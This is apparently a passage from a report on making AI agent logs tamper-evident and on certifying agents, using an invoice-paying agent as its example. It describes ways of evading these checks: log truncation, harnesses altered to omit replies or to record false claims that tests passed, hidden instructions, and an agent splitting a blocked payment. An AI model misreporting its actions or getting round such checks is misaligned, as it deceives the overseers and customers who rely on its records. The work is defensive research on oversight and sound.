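Here rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 3,000, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find that it stops matching at entry 40.

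Whoever altered the entry can also recompute the chain, since a laptop can compute 3,000 hashes in a fraction of a second. *Traceable World State* (2026) therefore calls its chained log for robots "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof". Someone who can replace the whole log and every outside copy of its hashes can build a new, internally consistent chain.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the vendor drops the last ten entries of March, the remaining 2,990 still form a valid chain, and the vendor doesn't have to recompute anything. Cryptographers call this a truncation attack (*No Decision Without a Record*, 2026).

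A checkpoint held by someone else remedies both problems. If the vendor sends the wholesaler the number of entries and the final hash at midnight on 31 March, it can no longer shorten or rewrite the March log without contradicting what it sent.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

Checking a single entry in a chain is awkward. To connect entry 40 to the final hash, an auditor needs the contents of all 2,960 entries after it, some of which may belong to other customers on a shared platform. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing entries in pairs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites.

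Take a log with eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8. The log hashes them in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78, then hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678. Hashing these two together gives a single hash, the root, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that the timber approval is entry 3, the vendor supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor does the rest:

1. Hash the timber entry to get h3.
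2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If they match, the timber entry was in the log when the vendor issued the checkpoint. The auditor learns this without reading the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The standard also puts one byte in front of entries and another in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

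A consistency proof compares two checkpoints and shows that the later log still begins with everything in the earlier one. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The vendor now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes the first two together and should get Monday's root. The auditor then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and should get Tuesday's root. If the vendor had altered the timber entry overnight, it could not find three hashes that pass both tests. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

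### Why someone else must hold the checkpoints

A vendor that keeps all the checkpoints can replace them along with the log. Giving checkpoints to outsiders doesn't fully prevent deception, because, as Laurie and colleagues warn, a misbehaving log operator can show different versions of the log to different clients. The vendor might send the wholesaler checkpoints for a log that contains a double payment, and send its assessor checkpoints for a log that doesn't. Each log would pass every consistency proof. The wholesaler and the assessor would discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints.

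Certificate Transparency, the project behind the public logs of website certificates, relies on publicly run monitors that regularly contact the logs and check that each new version contains the old one. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body, also has other parties check how a log is operating and add their own signatures to its checkpoints. Agent logs are harder for outsiders to monitor because a wholesaler's invoices are private and few people have a reason to check them. But the vendor can share a checkpoint without revealing anything about the entries, so it could send the same one to the wholesaler, an assessor and a public timestamping service.

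A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it, so a vendor can rewrite a new entry undetected until it issues the next checkpoint. The vendor has up to a month to do this if it issues checkpoints monthly, and up to an hour if it issues them hourly.

A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator, but this is true only if completeness means that no recorded decision was later removed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system, is more careful and lists completeness as a non-goal. Zhao and colleagues proved that sealing cannot show that a party's own log omits nothing.

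Some designs make omissions harder. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders outside the agent at five points, including its calls to the model and to its tools, and numbers the entries from each. If entry 212 follows entry 210, an auditor knows that entry 211 is missing. *No Decision Without a Record* requires the component that authorises actions to save a record before it allows each one, so a failed log server would stop the wholesaler's payments. Both designs cover only the actions that pass through them. If the agent has another way to reach the bank, neither will reveal payments made that way.

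### Attested execution

A vendor can falsify an entry before it enters the log, and every proof will still verify. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish this from tampering with entries the vendor has already committed to, and propose attested execution as the defence. Attested execution runs code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that this environment protects the code inside from the operating system and even from the machine's owner.

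For the invoice agent, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of the harness's code and configuration.
2. The harness runs in the protected hardware, which signs a report containing the hash of what it actually loaded.
3. The report also identifies a signing key that only the code inside can use.
4. The harness signs each log entry with this key and adds it to a Merkle tree whose checkpoints someone else holds.
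5. The auditor compares the report with the published hash, then checks the signatures, the inclusion proofs and the consistency proofs.

A vendor employee can no longer write a false entry by hand, because they can't sign it. To falsify the log, the vendor would have to run different code, which would change the hash in the report.

This is an improvement, but it depends on the hardware. An attacker who breaks into the protected environment or obtains the manufacturer's signing keys can produce false reports that look genuine. Ghanem and Al-Bander list such attacks as undetectable even at their highest evidence grade.

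The other weakness is that the hardware can confirm that code is unmodified, but not that it works properly. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of an agent that has followed a hidden instruction. The hardware still correctly confirms that the code is unmodified, because the instruction arrived as data. A harness with a faulty logging routine would pass too. The published hash is therefore only as useful as the inspection of the code, which someone other than the vendor must carry out. If the harness calls a model on another company's servers, the hardware's report doesn't cover that model.

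A log can be a valid record of only part of what happened, even when nobody meant to deceive. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that kept hashes of what it found at 3,413 public internet addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its tool might have stopped reading too early. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of a partly read page is still valid, so no signature or attestation would have revealed the problem. An AI agent that reads only the start of a long supplier contract could leave an equally valid record.

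### What harnesses record in practice

*Hearsay*, a study by Dai and colleagues, found no checkable record in any of sixteen agent frameworks. Three kept a log to which the framework only adds entries, and one of these computed a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen kept no such log. All sixteen have public source code, and most are coding tools. The study left out closed products, so a commercial platform for invoice agents might do better, though its customers would find it hard to tell.

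The team then tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to aider, a coding agent, and altering the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it recorded the model as stating that it had rerun all the tests and they had passed, though the model never wrote this. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

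SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records without anyone sabotaging it. Across 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), leaving the 19 incomplete records described earlier. It rejected 21 of the 37 because the model had sent several at once, and 14 because they included a setting it doesn't accept. The remaining two omissions are unexplained.

SWE-agent refused these calls, so the record omits actions that the model attempted but did not carry out. That is less serious than omitting a payment that was made, but an auditor would still want to know if an invoice agent had tried to pay a blocked supplier.

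The gaps also depended on the model. Using the same harness, SWE-agent, an automatic check found misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. This check was slightly less sensitive than the full count. A vendor that switches models can therefore make its logs less complete without changing the logging code.

### What readers can tell from a record

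Dai and colleagues used five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks to test whether close reading can expose a false record. Eight of the tasks recreate failures from real production systems, and six come from a standard benchmark. Three AI models, which the study calls examiners, read the record of each run, diagnosed the fault in the program, and quoted the passages they relied on. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code afterwards, neither of which came from the harness.

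In a separate test, the team copied each of 115 records and made one change to the copy, either deleting something, rewording something, or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Each examiner then judged single records without seeing the other version. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three judging each record and the majority deciding. Five other volunteers looked for the faults.

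| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, because examiners who saw only the finished code identified the fault in at most 17% of runs. However, readers were poor at noticing alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Claude performed best overall but missed half of the alterations.

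Suppose 30 of the wholesaler's 3,000 session records for March had been altered. At its rates, Claude would flag about 15 of them and about 154 unaltered ones. It would miss half the altered records, and more than nine in ten of the records it flagged would be unaltered. The human panel consisted of the researchers' acquaintances, so its rates may not hold for professional auditors.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. The team asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the records from the falsified aider runs were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude recognised the invented statement about the tests in all 14 cases, because the record showed no sign of a test run. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the same statement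 as the agent's own report every time.

The examiners also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each labelled the passages it had quoted, and the team compared the labels with a mechanical rule based on who wrote each passage. The rule was lenient and counted anything other than the agent's own words as corroborated, even if the harness had filed it. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, compared with 69% under the rule. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Human annotators agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 passages, so errors in the rule are unlikely to explain gaps as large as DeepSeek's and Gemini's.

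This matters for the judge models behind vendor dashboards, which read similar material. A judge can correctly identify what went wrong but misjudge how well the evidence supports that finding, so instructing it to rely only on corroborated evidence may achieve little.

### A second writer

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second writer, a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same run, called the ledger. A harness can write anything in its own log, but it has to call the model and act on its environment to get anything done, so the second writer records at those two boundaries. All model traffic passes through a relay that saves every request and reply. In the environment, the second writer records every program that starts and every file that changes. The ledger is itself a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

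Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record, one message, tool call or tool output at a time. If an item appears only in the ledger, the record has omitted it. The software also looks for items that appear only in the record, which were either invented or reworded. The study calls this the reverse check. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format.

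The comparison has to be mechanical. Simply giving the examiners the ledger along with the record did not make them any better at naming the fault.

Some mismatches are legitimate because a harness writes a few things that never cross either boundary, such as a closing message after the model has finished. The rules therefore include exemptions, which greatly affected the number of false alarms.

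The comparison caught all 28 of the falsified aider runs. The next test used 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek, in five formats, which the team had not used to develop the rules for matching entries. The comparison checked each record on its own, as an auditor would, and caught 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, 28 of 28 rewordings and 38 of 43 inventions. It also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, and one after the team read those records and added exemptions. Neither figure is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate, because the first comes from an unfinished list of exemptions and the second from a list fitted to the same records.

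The team therefore ran a stricter test, fixing all the rules and exemptions before the records existed. It covered 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of these, all for real gaps in SWE-agent's records. To make sure the reverse check wasn't too lax, the team also ran it on clean records paired with ledgers from different tasks, and it flagged every mismatch.

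The other two harnesses went through the same test later. None of their 56 clean records set off the reverse check, and the comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations, though five of those 52 depend on the team having later corrected its scoring script. With no false alarms in 140 clean records, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, the wholesaler's 3,000 sessions would produce about 60 false alarms, a manageable number to investigate.

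The team also set a model to defeat the checks, which exposed one weakness that a small repair then closed.

Recording at both boundaries exposed false results that the model's traffic alone could not. In 14 further runs, the team altered a harness to report failed tests as passed, both in its record and to the model, so the record matched the model's side of the ledger. But the environment side showed that the test program had ended with an error. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test failed, and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. An invoice harness could similarly report to the model that the timber had arrived when it hadn't, and only a record from the purchasing system would contradict it.

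The overhead is modest. The relay added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs roughly as much storage as the records it checks, although the team's version used nearly three times as much because it saved duplicates. A deployer would also have to protect a second store of confidential invoices.

### Who runs the second writer

*Hearsay* is careful work. The team registered its experiments in advance and reported every prediction that failed. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written. But one research team ran all the tests, on five harnesses, and every task was a programming job of at most seven minutes. Those conditions differ from those of an invoice agent that works all month and acts through other companies' services, and nobody has published a comparable test of one.

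The method can also miss a change to the last tool output of a run. If the harness doesn't send that output back to the model, the model side has no record of it, and the environment side records only whether the program succeeded. One of the two alterations missed in the strict test was of this kind. An invoice agent's last output could well be the payment confirmation, which the wholesaler would need to check against its bank statement.

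A more basic limit is that whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues assumed an honest operator and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the relay. On a bought platform, the vendor would normally be the operator. A second writer installed by the vendor could catch bugs like SWE-agent's, but it wouldn't protect the wholesaler from a dishonest vendor. Checkpoints held by someone else would stop the vendor from rewriting the ledger later, but they wouldn't show that it was accurate in the first place.

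The model provider may keep its own copy of each call, which would give an auditor an outside check on the ledger. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the strict test, and every one matched the ledger. For the two harnesses it tested later, it could retrieve copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, but those all matched too. Providers may not keep copies for long, and the team fetched these within 24 hours, so an auditor should arrange access in advance. The copies are also less useful if the platform vendor runs the model, because both records then belong to the same company.

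The wholesaler probably can't put a relay between the vendor's harness and the model, but it controls several of the systems that the agent sends requests to. Its purchasing and payment software can log every request the agent makes, with the time, the arguments and the reply, and the vendor can't edit that log. If the vendor's record shows that the agent looked up the timber delivery but the purchasing system logged no such request, one of the two records is wrong. The wholesaler still wouldn't know what the model read or why it approved the invoice. To find out, it would need the vendor to let someone else run the relay, or the model provider to release its copies.

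## How an outside certifier could turn records into a verdict

Before a certifier can reach a verdict from records, someone has to decide what the records must show. Suppose the vendor claims that its invoice agent "follows the wholesaler's payment policy". The certifier needs to know which version of the policy applies, whether the claim covers every payment or only most, and which record would reveal a breach. If the parties answer these questions after reading the logs, the vendor can pick the answers that suit its agent.

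Zhao and colleagues therefore call a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies four things in advance:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period covered
3. the records that would settle the claim, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them
4. the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The idea comes from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. Under it, practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

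Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. It is supported if every relevant action met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### One claim about emails, with five sets of evidence

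Zhao and colleagues use a hypothetical teaching example in which a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but doesn't specify a policy, period or record. The auditor rewrites this as a claim that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

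For each such email, P-7 requires a grant, which is a recorded permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server (which issues permissions to software) logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every external delivery along with the attachment's hash. The verdict depends on what the auditor finds in them:

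1. The auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent can email any address and that the firm set up an approval step. It contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.
2. All three logs agree about one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient four seconds later. This email met P-7, but the claim also depends on all the others.
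3. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under an employee's account, but the server's log is complete for the period and holds no matching grant. This email broke P-7, so the claim is contradicted.
4. For a further email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. This email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.
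5. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth, but a person may have sent it from the same account. It stays undecidable until another record shows who did.

The missing grant counts as a breach in the third case because the server's log is complete and would have contained any grant that existed. It does not count as a breach in the fourth case because the lost hour of the log might have contained a grant. The unauthorised email to the press address alone contradicts the claim, even if every other record for March has disappeared. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

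This gives firms an incentive to lose incriminating logs, because doing so changes the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records can't settle a claim. A certifier should place it on whoever was responsible for keeping the records, by refusing a certificate until the records support the claim.

### Why the agent's own log can never support the claim

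A history is everything that happened in March, including what each system recorded. The auditor's decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose two histories leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule is applied to the same records in both cases, so it returns the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

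An auditor who reads only the agent's log can never return "supported", even if every entry conforms and the log is signed and checkpointed. The agent could send an unapproved email and leave it out of the log, which would make a true claim false without changing what the auditor sees.

The mail gateway's log resolves the deadlock because it shows the extra email. But in the example, different teams at the same firm run the agent and the gateway. Zhao and colleagues treat a separate team as independent, which is reasonable for an internal audit. An outsider who distrusts the whole firm would want a record kept outside it. The wholesaler is in a better position because the vendor runs the agent, the wholesaler runs the purchasing system, and neither controls the bank.

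### Three conditions on the evidence

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. One is coverage, which normally means that a record kept by someone other than the audited party includes every relevant action. The auditor compares this record, such as a bank statement, with the agent's log and looks for entries that appear in only one of them. If a payment appears only on the bank statement, the log is incomplete, and if it appears only in the log, either the entry is false or the payment failed.

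A person's approval must also cover the details of the action. Suppose a bookkeeper clicks "approve" on a £6,200 invoice, and the agent then sends the money to the wrong account. A log that records only the click would not show the error. Under a draft framework from IETF (2026), a confirmation in the agent's own interface therefore counts as authorization only if it is tied to a grant from the authorization server. The framework also describes transaction tokens, short-lived permissions that stop working if someone changes the amount.

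The IETF framework's minimum audit record includes the action requested but not its recipient or amount, so a deployer that logged only the minimum could not prove what the bookkeeper had approved. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes pairing a signed record of the exact request authorised with a record of the request sent. A match wouldn't show that the bookkeeper understood the request. Approving every action separately may make people careless, so Zhao and colleagues accept one approval for a defined batch.

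The last condition is that the log must be complete as well as intact, since a log can lose entries and still pass verification. *No Decision Without a Record* demonstrates this with a gate that must save a record before it allows a tool call. When the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk, crashes lost seven decisions that the gate had already sent out, yet every hash chain still verified. With the normal setting, the gate lost none in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. A certifier should therefore check even obscure settings like this one.

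### A certification layer for the invoice agent

A certifier could assemble these parts into a working arrangement for the wholesaler. It would need records from several writers:

| Record | Who writes it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | The vendor's harness | What the model read and which tools it asked for |
| Model traffic | The model's developer, or a relay that the vendor doesn't run | Whether the session log omits or alters the model's replies |
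| Grants | The wholesaler's authorization server | Who approved which payment, for how much and to which account |
| Lookups, orders and deliveries | The wholesaler's purchasing system | Whether the agent looked up the order and whether the goods arrived |
| Payments | The bank | How much money left the account and where it went |

The wholesaler also puts a gate in front of its payment system and sets it to refuse any payment it can't record. By default, the product that *No Decision Without a Record* examines lets the call run when the gate doesn't respond, and leaves a marker to show that this happened. The certifier has to confirm that someone changed that default.

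The certifier should count payments from the bank statement, because the gate's log lists only decisions. In the 70 runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client, and 4,548 arrived after the client's two-second deadline, when a strict client would already have refused the call.

The gate should log refusals as well. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework from the same group as the email case, notes that an auditor without that context can't tell a clean action from a retry that got round the policy. If the gate refuses a payment of £5,400 and the agent then makes two of £2,700 to the same supplier, each payment looks acceptable on its own.

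The vendor sends hourly checkpoints of the session log to the wholesaler, the certifier and a public timestamping service. The wholesaler should do the same with its own records, because it too has an interest in the result. The certifier gets read-only access to the agent's configuration, its version history and the fields needed for matching. It opens full invoices only if they are in its sample or if something doesn't match.

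The certifier's work for March would then run as follows:

1. It agrees the claims and decision rules with the vendor and the wholesaler before it sees any records.
2. It checks the logs against the checkpoints it already holds.
3. It takes each payment on the bank statement and looks for the matching order, delivery, session and grant (or the standing rule that allows payments under £5,000).
4. It works in the other direction, from the session log to the bank.
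5. It investigates every mismatch and records which ones it could not resolve.
6. It gives a random sample of invoices to a bookkeeper for the questions that a program can't answer.

The agent needs its own login to the bank and the purchasing system. If it shares one with an employee, the certifier may not be able to tell who made a payment, as with the fourth email.

Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside, but a certifier has to account for it. A random 10% sample of the month's 3,000 invoices has only a 10% chance of including a particular bad payment. If the sample of 300 contains no breaches, the certifier can be 95% confident that there were no more than 28 in the whole month. That supports the claim that fewer than 1% of payments broke the policy, but not that none did. If the sample contained a single breach, it would not settle whether the rate was below 1%.

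The claims need careful wording, because an agent that is right 98% of the time will contradict any claim about "every payment" within days. Such claims make sense for limits that software enforces and a program can check in full, such as the £5,000 cap. For matters of judgement, the parties should agree a tolerable error rate beforehand.

A named assessor at the certifier signs the verdict on each claim and lists the missing records. The vendor can add comments but can't change the text. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three possible certifiers. A platform knows its own system best but may use safety rules to keep rivals out. A government body has more authority but may update its rules too slowly. Independent auditors who work to published requirements under public oversight are less influenced by the platform's incentives, though their independence still depends on who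 chooses and pays them. Zhang and Xu think the choice should depend on the risks. A platform's own review may suit low-risk uses that it has little reason to block. Independent certification becomes more attractive when, for example, the platform competes with the agents' providers. They would hold independent certifiers responsible for grossly negligent reviews.

### What the certificate should contain

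A buyer should be able to compare the certificate with the agent it is using. For the wholesaler, it might contain the following entries:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, harness release 8.3, with a hash of its code and settings |
| Model | The developer, model name and exact version |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the mailbox and purchasing system; pays suppliers already on file; cannot edit bank details |
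| Policy | Payment policy, version 4 |
| Period and records | 1 to 31 March, with the writer of each record |
| Verdicts | Cap on automatic payments: supported. Fewer than 1% of payments in breach: undecidable, one breach in the sample |
| Exclusions | Invoices in foreign currencies; payments made by staff |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue, with a new reconciliation every quarter |
| Changes that end or suspend it | A new model, a new tool, a higher cap |
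| Signatory | The assessor's name and where to appeal |

Zhang and Xu argue that certification should be specific to a task, so permission to compare products would not extend to paying for them. The certificate above similarly covers paying known suppliers but not adding new ones.

Several proposals use cryptography to tie a certificate to one version of an agent. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), the certificate names the model version and contains a hash of the list of tools. The system recomputes the hash while the agent runs and denies access if it has changed. This would catch a vendor that quietly added a tool for editing bank details. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface, so a vendor could change what a tool does without changing the hash.

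### Expiry, retesting and revocation

The certificate needs an expiry date because people use it to predict how the agent will behave later. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. A verdict on a past period, such as March, doesn't expire, because the facts about that period don't change.

A certificate needs more than a date, because the vendor may replace the model the following week. The certificate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) becomes invalid after any change to the agent's code or model version. This rule is easy to enforce, but each certificate would last only about a week if the vendor updates its agent weekly.

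Aviation has a more workable approach. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for qualifying software tools. The standard defines which changes require requalification, and the applicant, not the certifier, has to prove that a change is harmless. The paper also criticizes AI governance documents for being valid forever by default. That criticism doesn't apply to AIUC-1's certificates, but requiring the applicant to prove that a change is harmless would improve them.

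AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has the fullest list of events that should prompt a reassessment. These include a serious incident, a new kind of user, and changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions, spending authority, memory or logging. AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts if the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected.

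For the invoice agent, the certifier could sort changes into three groups. A new colour scheme on the dashboard would need no action. If the agent got new standing instructions, the vendor would have to rerun an agreed set of test invoices within a week and send the results to the certifier. If the agent got a new model, a higher payment cap or a tool that can edit bank details, the certifier would suspend the certificate until it had retested the agent. The wholesaler could keep using the agent during a suspension by having a person approve every payment.

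Revocation is for more serious problems. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would allow a certificate to be suspended or revoked after a serious incident, if the evidence turns out to be wrong, or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. It would publish each revocation in a public tamper-evident log, so that insurers, regulators and operators see the same status. For the agent's own credentials, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests marking a withdrawn agent as retired instead of deleting it, so that its audit records survive.

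A vendor could lose many customers because of a mistaken suspension. To address this problem on platforms that suspend other companies' agents, Zhang and Xu would put a time limit on emergency suspensions, require platforms to log their technical reasons, and give the agent's provider a chance to fix the fault, appeal and reapply. A certifier should offer the same protections.

### Certificates that limit an agent's autonomy

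In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a different kind of third-party certificate. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The invoice agent is roughly at level 4, where a person approves only consequential actions and deals with problems the agent can't resolve. At level 5, the user can only watch and press an emergency stop.

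To get a certificate, the developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent will stay at or below a certain level of autonomy. The certifier runs private tests and either issues the certificate or sends the case back. If the model, tools or environment change, the developer repeats the process, though a minor change may get a faster review.

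Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by first running it on test tasks without help, then allowing more and more user involvement until it succeeds often enough. But an agent may need help either because its developer designed it to ask or because it isn't capable enough to work alone. A more capable model could remove the second reason, so the wholesaler couldn't conclude from a low autonomy score that the agent will keep asking for help.

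An autonomy certificate and an audited claim would complement each other. Before buying the agent, the wholesaler would learn from the certificate that large payments should be referred to a person, and the audit would later establish whether this happened in March.

### Confidential records, cost and refusal of access

An outside certifier would see suppliers' bank details, prices and perhaps personal data. The certifier can limit this exposure by supplying a program that does much of the matching inside the wholesaler's own systems and sends out only the mismatches. Zhao and colleagues advise that an independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs.

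Replacing values with hashes gives limited protection. There are only about 500,000 possible amounts below £5,000, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the wholesaler would have to mix a secret value into each hash.

The certifier also does not need to rely heavily on the model's written reasoning. AIUC argues that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and recommends relying on inputs, tool calls, approvals and results instead.

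A company of this size would need little computing time. The gate in *No Decision Without a Record* handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer on a laptop, so at ten tool calls per invoice, it would process the month's 3,000 invoices in under nine minutes. The staff work would take longer. Fin estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, and a bookkeeper who spent five minutes on each of 300 sampled invoices would need 25 hours.

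A small deployer could save money if the vendor's customers shared one set of tests of the standard product and each paid only for a check of its own settings and payments. But the shared tests can't replace that check. Even AIUC, which sells certification, warns that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular customer has set up its system properly.

A vendor may also refuse to hand over its session logs. The certifier could still check payments against the bank's records, the orders and the deliveries, but it could not determine what the model read or which tool calls the harness refused before they reached the wholesaler's systems. The certificate should list claims about those as undecidable. The wholesaler has the most leverage before it signs the contract, which is when Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask who writes each record and whether their auditor can obtain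 it.

Zhang and Xu consider another kind of refusal, in which a platform blocks other companies' agents from its users' accounts. The wholesaler would face this if its accounting software accepted only the software maker's own agent. Under their scheme, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still block one for documented breaches. Such a rule would probably require legislation. They defend the scheme with an economic model and simulations based on assumed values, so they haven't shown how large the benefit would be in practice.

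### Rules that a program cannot check

Some policies are so vague that no record can show whether an agent followed them. A program can check "pay no more than £5,000", but not "refer anything suspicious to a person". Zhao and colleagues say their method cannot check such rules, and give the example of a rule that an email must not disclose identifying information.

The wholesaler can make part of a vague rule precise. "Suspicious" could include any invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days, or any amount more than three times the supplier's usual bill. For the rest, two bookkeepers could separately label the same sample, using written examples, and the certifier could report how often they agreed. If they disagree about a fifth of the invoices, a claim of 98% compliance with the rule means little.

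A certifier might use a language model or a set of automatic rules for this work, but it should first compare the tool with a trivial rule. CatchBench, a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations by Zhao and colleagues, tests whether a tool can spot agents with more permissions than they need. A set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601. The security rules' score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the configurations came from, so the overall score is a poor guide to how the tool would perform for a particular customer.

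### Which parts exist today

Certificates for individual agents are already on sale. BSI, the British standards and certification company, offers the operational-controls audit for one of them, AIUC-1. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, reports that AIUC-1's auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. But tamper-evident logs are optional in the July 2026 text of AIUC-1, so a vendor could pass with logs it can edit without detection.

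Banks, purchasing systems, mail gateways and authorization servers already keep records, but these don't always include the identifiers needed to match them. The standards for linking those records to an agent's actions are unfinished. An IETF working group has adopted the framework *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as a draft. Munoz's signed records are one individual's proposal. Another IETF draft, still at an early stage, outlines an audit architecture that would connect a user's intent, the delegation to an agent, the authorization and the action.

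The gate that records before it acts exists as software, but the published measurements come from a development version on one laptop. The version-bound certificates, autonomy certificates and public revocation logs are proposals, though *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* included a pilot. No agent in it reached the 95% coverage of applicable regulations that the paper's proposed certificate would require.

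Nobody has tested whether auditors who use the three verdicts choose the right one, but Zhao and colleagues outline a way to do so. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, re-sign what remained, and give the result to auditors. They would then count the correct verdicts and false accusations, and measure how long each check took.

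## How much each kind of independence adds

The wholesaler may be able to afford only one improvement to the checks on its invoice agent. It could hire an outside firm, use a checker built on different technology, or get records that the vendor can't rewrite. In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander published a protocol for comparing such options. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

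They also calculated what share of an agent's missed faults different audits would reveal. **These percentages follow from values they chose, and none is a measurement of a deployed agent.** The percentages help identify which assumptions matter, but they can't predict how many faults a real audit would find.

### Three grades and the weakest link

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Evidence |
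|---|---|---|---|
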